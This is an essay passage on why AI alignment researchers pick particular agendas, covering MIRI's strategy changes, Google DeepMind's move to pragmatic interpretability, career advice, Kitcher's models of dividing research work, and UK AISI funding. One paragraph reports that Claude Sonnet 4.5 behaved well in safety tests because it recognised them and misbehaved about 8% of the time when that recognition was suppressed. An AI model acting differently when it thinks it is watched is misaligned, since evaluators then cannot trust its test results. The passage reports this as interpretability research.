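Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong. A strategy update from MIRI (2024) lists the changes in its main work since then.

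| Period | MIRI's main work |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations |
| 2017 to 2020 | Alignment research with much more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a new plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

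MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons for the latest move. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to a long halt to the most advanced AI development. The strategy update added that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI had predicted. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 9 years.

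These reasons concern tractability, timelines and politics, not takeoff speed. They also show that a belief needn't push people steadily in one direction. People who lose faith in experiments may turn to theory, but those who lose faith in all technical work may give up theory too.

One staff member dissented in a note to the update, arguing that in the medium to long term research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage". In the Roy model, the move could make sense even if the dissenter was right about MIRI's skills. If MIRI could produce five times as much research as policy work, policy would still be the better choice once a unit of it was worth more than five units of research. The dissenter also disagreed about the relative value of the work, and expected more from influencing AI companies and building a consensus among researchers than from regulation within the next few years.

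MIRI is poor evidence about training, though, because an organisation can change its agenda by changing its staff. MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams because of its new strategy. In a reply to Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team mentioned a new governance team and said that MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before. If the policy staff were new hires and the theorists had left, MIRI's agenda would have changed without any individual changing theirs. To use MIRI as evidence, someone would have to find out what each researcher employed there in 2020 did next.

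Neel Nanda's change is easier to interpret because he stayed in the same job. When Wiblin (2025) interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July, Nanda had already given up hoping that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. That December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained why his team now preferred problems where it could test its progress on today's models.

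Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons in more detail. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into readable features. It predicted that a classifier built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and considered AGI in two to five years likely enough that it valued quick results.

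Nanda's degree in pure mathematics hadn't changed, so it can't explain why he changed course. His team moved because its members' beliefs changed, but their skills probably affected where they went next. They chose problems that suited skills they had learned in interpretability, such as manipulating a model's internal activity and investigating strange behaviour in depth. They had learned these skills at work, so a study that counted only degrees as training would miss them.

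### Why stated reasons may be rationalisations

People often explain a decision after making it, to an audience they want to persuade. Nanda's team called on other researchers to join it, and MIRI's update directed readers to its job listings. Both therefore had good reason to present their choices as a response to evidence and to say less about funding, personal taste or what an employer wanted.

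The order of events can rule out some explanations for a change of mind. Google DeepMind's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that had stopped misbehaving in safety tests because it recognised them. When researchers at Anthropic altered its internal activity to suppress this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. A simple method based on a single pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders. The example supports the team's new approach, but it can't be what first changed Nanda's mind, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, two months after his interview with Wiblin.

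When researchers give several reasons for their approach, it is harder to tell which one mattered. The team wrote that it would prefer quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and that its concern about short timelines would also be enough to justify much of its approach. If either reason is enough on its own, the team would have made the same choice without the other, so even a completely honest account wouldn't reveal the effect of timelines.

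Critics commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offered explanations that the team didn't. One suspected that the effective altruism movement had steered a generation of safety researchers towards modest, measurable projects and away from deep science. Another thought interpretability had been so popular partly because the community admired one of the field's leading figures too much. On these accounts, community drives both researchers' beliefs and their choice of work. A third reader objected that some people simply believe modest projects can greatly reduce risk. The disagreement is hard to settle from public statements, because people hold beliefs absorbed from their community just as sincerely as those they worked out alone.

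People's statements about their future work can also be unreliable. Five to six months after Gates's interviews, 82 researchers replied to a follow-up, and 12 of them said the conversation had led them to do something new at work. None of the 12 had told Gates they were interested in alignment research. Half of the 82 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, so changing someone's mind seems much easier than changing what they do.

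Stated reasons for changing research direction deserve more trust when they are embarrassing to admit, because people have less reason to invent them. For example, MIRI's leaders wrote in 2020 that the research push they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and Nanda's team admitted to significant tactical errors. Such admissions are rare and, as one commenter told Nanda, most people change direction quietly, so the public cases may not be typical.

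### A study that could settle the matter

A convincing study would start before people choose a research agenda. Researchers could recruit mathematics and computer science students who are curious about AI safety and record their degrees, temperament, community ties and beliefs. They would test the students' skills directly and ask for their beliefs about takeoff as probabilities, such as the chance that AI goes from human level to far beyond it within a year.

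They would then change training and belief separately. Some students, chosen by lottery, would get a place on a course in proof or in machine learning engineering. A second lottery would assign some of them to a seminar on takeoff speed lasting several weeks, since five minutes of reading does so little. The three causal pictures predict different results:

| | Effect of the course in proof | Effect of a seminar that makes more people expect a fast takeoff |
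|---|---|---|
| Training acts directly | More people choose theory, with no change in beliefs | No change in choices |
| Training shapes belief | More people expect a fast takeoff and choose theory | More people choose theory |
| A common cause drives both | No change | No change in choices |

More than one explanation could be partly true, and the study would then show how much each contributes. The researchers would need to record the jobs people applied for as well as the jobs they got. Otherwise, a mathematician who wanted to do theory but got an offer only from an interpretability team would appear to prefer interpretability.

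MATS could test the influence of mentors in a similar way. When mentors from two agendas both want an applicant who likes both agendas equally, MATS could assign the applicant to one of the mentors at random and check three years later what the applicant works on. If most people stay with the agenda they were assigned, neither their training nor their original beliefs can explain which of the two they ended up in.

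Testing the seminar would require a large sample. Suppose it made 10 in every 100 engineers expect a fast takeoff who otherwise wouldn't have. Using the invented figures, the percentage choosing theory would rise by 4 points, from 18% to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,560 engineers each in the seminar and comparison groups. The total of over 3,100 is more than the 2,203 applicants to MATS's summer 2026 programme. A larger change in belief would need far fewer people, but a seminar that changed beliefs that much might be hard to distinguish from indoctrination.

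Nobody can assign whole degrees by lottery, so the course would measure the effect of weeks of training, not years. Where universities admit students by exam score, researchers could partly fill this gap by comparing people who just passed the cut-off for a mathematics degree with those who just missed it and studied something else. The two groups should be alike in temperament and early beliefs, but few of them would ever work on alignment, so researchers would probably have to combine records from many universities and years.

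## Career advice by background, and what it does to the field

Until someone runs a study like that, newcomers have to choose an agenda using general advice. Advisers often tailor it to readers' backgrounds, so it could itself help turn mathematicians into theorists and engineers into experimenters. It also affects the whole field, because many newcomers read the same few pages.

### What advisers tell mathematicians and engineers

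80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* suggests that strong software engineers could apply for empirical jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning, and that people who are very strong in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theory. This advice would keep both groups near their old subject. It is based on personal fit, which 80,000 Hours thinks is probably the main thing that determines how much impact someone has in these roles.

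80,000 Hours finds it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s, but doesn't think this should put people off a doctorate that suits them, because a good fit probably adds more impact than the delay removes. Its test for theorists is whether they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had spent their undergraduate years aiming for one. A gifted engineer might pass, but would find it harder than a mathematician to know. A philosopher with no quantitative training gets little encouragement to do either kind of work.

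*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) also bases its advice on personal fit, because Rogers-Smith had no strong view about which kind of work was most valuable and thought most people in the field saw good work to do in both theory and experiments. In the Roy model, this means leaving out v and choosing by s alone. He steers strong engineers towards engineering jobs and suggests theory to people who love it and have the mathematics for it.

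He also warns that theory is much riskier, because it builds fewer transferable skills and earns less credibility outside the field, and he admits several times that he doesn't really know how people get into it. He gives engineers detailed instructions, down to which papers to reproduce, but gives mathematicians interested in theory only a few suggestions, such as spending about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. The guide may therefore lead some mathematicians to choose experiments because the route is clearer.

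Rogers-Smith recommends an exercise based on the work of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. You ask which aptitudes you could become great at, and then how you could use them on the problems you care about. This is also advice about personal fit, but it concerns aptitudes rather than academic subjects, so it could lead people towards their old subject or away from it. A mathematics graduate, for example, might decide that she could be a great manager.

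Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) also begins with fit. He thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one usually matters more than the difference between two safety jobs. But he gives most newcomers similar research advice. He says even theoretically minded people should learn to code and work with models regularly, and should assume their conceptual ideas are useless until they have turned them into code or proofs. He advises this because mentors are scarce and beginners need quick feedback. A mathematician who followed this advice would move away from her old subject, at least at first, although Ngo counts alignment theory among the three most promising kinds of research.

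An FAQ that a mathematician wrote for colleagues in 2026 encourages them to use their mathematics in alignment research. The author credits two AI systems with help, and LessWrong rejected the FAQ automatically under a rule against AI-assisted writing. Its arguments therefore missed the scrutiny that forum readers usually give, though they may still be right. The author finds parts of agent foundations as beautiful as pure mathematics, and argues that AI can now do the routine machine learning while people choose the right questions. The author thinks mathematicians should help choose them because nobody has better taste in questions, but the FAQ gives no evidence for this. Its advice comes closer to comparative advantage than the other advice does, because it considers what AI can do as well as what mathematicians can do.

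The longer guides agree on personal fit, but they aren't independent. Ngo gave feedback on Rogers-Smith's guide, Neel Nanda helped start it, and 80,000 Hours thanks Rogers-Smith for his help with its own review. The guide and the review use much the same test for theorists, and both quote Google DeepMind's test for engineers, which is to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. If one is wrong about who suits which work, the other probably is too. None of the advisers reports what happened to people who followed the advice.

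### When everyone makes the best choice

Advice can be right for each reader and still produce a poor result if everybody follows it. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) illustrated this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guessing and building models, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they have not found the structure.

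Suppose ten alignment researchers can each join approach A or approach B. With n people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 2) and B with probability 0.3n/(n + 2), and the success of one has no bearing on the other. If they all join the approach that is more likely to succeed, they all join A, which then has a 50% chance. If they divide themselves, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is:

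1 − (chance that A fails × chance that B fails)

With six on A and four on B, this is 1 − (0.55 × 0.80), or 56%.

| Working on A | Working on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 49% | 10% | 54% |
| 7 | 3 | 47% | 18% | 56.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 45% | 20% | 56% |
| 2 | 8 | 30% | 24% | 47% |

The first person to leave A makes the most difference. A's chance falls by less than one percentage point, because nine people remain, while B's rises from zero to 10%.

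Kitcher used slightly different formulas. In one of them, an approach with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. He also assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two approaches can't both succeed. A community of N people should then divide its work if:

ln(p_A/p_B) < kN

Rearranging this gives the rule of thumb that someone should start on B once A has reached more than 1 − p_B/p_A of its full potential. If B is half as promising as A, that point is 50%. If B is a tenth as promising, it is 90%. So someone who thinks agent foundations is only a tenth as promising as interpretability could still want a few people to do it, if interpretability has nearly all the people it can use.

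Kitcher also noticed that selfish researchers might divide themselves among approaches better than high-minded ones. Suppose everyone who worked on a successful approach has an equal chance of winning a prize. If all ten work on A, each has a 5% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to B would have 10%. Researchers gain by switching to B until seven or eight are left on A, which is close to the best division.

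Many alignment researchers say they want to do the most good, which should also lead them to spread across approaches. If each joined the approach where they would add most to the group's chance of success, seven would work on A and three on B. But each has to know what the others are working on. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, each of whom could see only what colleagues within a certain distance were doing. When everyone could see everyone, most worked on the harder project, as they should have. As that distance shrank, a majority chose the easier one, and eventually nobody chose the harder one.

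The same thing can happen to the ten researchers. Suppose one of them can see only one colleague, who works on A. As far as she can tell, joining that colleague would raise the chance of success from 20% to 30%, while starting B would raise it to 28%, so she joins A. If all ten are in her position, all ten join A, and each believes she has made the choice that helps most.

Disagreement about how hard the projects are caused smaller errors. In one set of simulations by Muldoon and Weisberg, it put between 1% and 7% of the 500 scientists on the wrong project, generally the easier one. With only 50 scientists, about 17% were on the wrong project, with too many on the harder one. Alignment researchers disagree widely about which agendas are tractable, and the number of people on any one agenda is often closer to 50 than to 500, so disagreement may not always send people to easier work.

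### Training as an unplanned division of labour

Varied training can spread researchers out even if they know nothing about one another. Suppose six of the ten researchers are engineers, who suit A, and four are mathematicians, who suit B. If they all follow their training, six work on A and four on B, which gives a 56% chance of success. If the mathematicians work at half speed on A, putting everyone on A gives a 48% chance, so the division adds 8 percentage points instead of 6. Kitcher left differences in talent out of his model, but *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of later models, argues that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences between researchers.

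On this view, advisers who tell people to follow their personal fit may be helping the field in a way none of them mentions. If mathematicians followed Ngo's advice and stayed with experiments, they would reduce the spread of research approaches.

But the proportions depend on who happens to enter the field. If eight of the ten were mathematicians who could do either kind of work equally well, following their training would put eight people on B and give a 47% chance of success, which is worse than if they had all joined A. There is no reason to expect the number of students who choose mathematics to match the number AI safety needs. Whether personal fit or Ngo's advice serves the field better depends on how close empirical work is to having all the people it can use, and nobody has measured that.

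The benefit also depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. If B could succeed only in cases where A did, dividing the group six to four would lower its chance from 50% to 45%. Kitcher assumes that they never both succeed, in which case the split would raise the chance to 65%. Researchers with different training can still choose approaches that fail for the same reason. A complexity theorist and an engineer who both work on debate rely on the same claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two agendas that each need another ten years would both fail if a fast takeoff began next year, whatever their researchers had studied.

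Some approaches achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. Kitcher modelled this with a second formula, in which returns rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A researcher who switches to such an approach alone adds almost nothing, so nobody switches, although the community would gain if several people moved together. Kitcher's solution was for the head of a laboratory to switch and bring a whole group of students along. A funder can also move a group. Career advice moves people one at a time, so it is poorly suited to building up a field as small as agent foundations, whereas an organisation such as Resolution could fill several theory posts at once.

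### Problems that suit nobody's training

A field can have people from many disciplines and still neglect its most important problem if that problem suits none of them. John Wentworth makes a version of this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly choose problems on which they can make progress instead of the problems that must be solved to make AI safe.

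Looking under the light first can be sensible for someone who isn't sure where the keys are. Suppose there is an 80% chance they are in the park, where a search in the dark finds them one time in ten, and a 20% chance they are under the light, where a search finds them nine times in ten. A single search has an 18% chance of finding them under the light and an 8% chance in the park. But if the first search under the light fails, a second one there has only about a 2% chance, while a search in the park has about a 10% chance. If ten people all search under the light, their chance of finding the keys is at most 20%. If two search there and eight search the park, each independently, the chance is about 65%.

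So the objection could be that too many people run experiments on today's models, even if the experiments are worthwhile. The September 2025 count, with far more people in interpretability than in agent foundations, looks as if researchers are crowding into the easier work. But headcounts don't show which work is most useful, and much of the disagreement about Wentworth's essay is about that. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth had praised as an exception, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. The organiser considered work on debate vitally important and thought demonstrations of dangerous behaviour had probably influenced policy more than deeper science had. Another reader thought interpretability researchers could stay in their field and choose questions closer to the hard part of the problem.

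Varied training only partly answers Wentworth. Suppose there is a third approach, C, that is exactly as promising as B, but nobody has trained for it, so two people working on it achieve what one trained person would. If the ten researchers follow their training, nobody works on C. Moving one person from A and one from B to C would raise the group's chance of success from 56% to about 58%. Researchers choosing by personal fit would never pick C, because they all fit something else better, while those choosing by comparative advantage could pick it only if someone first noticed that it existed.

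Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. They don't need the doctorate itself, and he has only an undergraduate degree. He argues that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, and that people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools. If so, training matters a lot, but more for its breadth than its subject. Wentworth's recruits would still work on the problems their tools suit, as other researchers do, but they would have more tools. He offers no data on whether physicists have made more progress on these problems than others.

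### Funding by discipline

*Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) argues that institutions can play a major part in how researchers divide up their work, but notes the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, avoids some of those difficulties by asking researchers to apply their existing methods to new problems.

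The fund began in 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI offers up to £1 million to researchers in disciplines from computer science to cognitive science. The UK government also announced up to £5 million of cloud computing to go with the grants, for experiments that most universities couldn't afford. The fund's advisers include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

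Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the research priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The theoretical end is mostly academic subjects: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. Cognitive science comes further down. The empirical end is mostly kinds of alignment work, such as interpretability, benchmark design and methods for training a model further. Complexity theorists can therefore look for their own subject on the list, but engineers would look for a kind of work.

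Under each subject, the institute restates part of the alignment problem as a question specialists would recognise. In UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the task is to find formal guarantees for scalable oversight or prove that none exist. In UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it is to find incentives that lead strategic AI systems to behave well, and to check whether a proposal still works under a different definition of equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy). These restated questions let economists work on technical alignment without training a neural network, and they provide the clear entry point that mathematicians at the University of Sydney's programme had said they lacked.

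The fund's priorities are based on the needs of the field. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Kitcher's argument implies that a funder should do this, paying for whatever work existing researchers have left short of people. The approach could go wrong if the community had good reasons for its low opinion of those areas. UK AISI partly guards against this in its own research by using experiments to check that theoretical results apply to real systems.

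The fund also looks for people who aren't reading career advice about AI safety. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), posted in August 2025 on a discussion board for users of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, advertised an invitation-only meeting in London. Irving wrote that a core theme of both the fund and the meeting was getting more experts in complexity theory, other kinds of theory and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. A mathematician who answered would have reached alignment because of her discipline, so the fund may strengthen the association that the common claim describes.

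The 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to the full £1 million, but the amounts don't show whether the grants moved anybody into the field permanently. Kyle Myers's comparison of scientists who did and didn't win NIH money suggests a test. The institute could follow the complexity theorists it funded and those it nearly funded, and count how many in each group still work on alignment in 2031.

Career advice that lists subjects also misses questions that fall between them. For example, the theory of debate depends on how delicate people's real arguments are, but psychologists might not think to ask about this.

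The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pairs researchers from fields such as mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy with AI safety mentors for about three months. A neuroscientist doesn't have to find a question already labelled as neuroscience, because she and her mentor can work out which parts of her field are useful. This approach suits problems that nobody has stated yet, but it depends heavily on the mentor, who may steer the fellow towards an existing agenda.

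PIBBSS doesn't appear to have published a comparison between its fellows and similar applicants it turned away, so its effect on what people work on is unknown. As with the short courses, counting the people who stay in AI safety wouldn't be enough. A better measure would be how many still use their original discipline three years later, on problems nobody was working on when they arrived. If most of the neuroscientists had become ordinary machine learning engineers by then, the fellowship would have added people to the field without widening its range of approaches.
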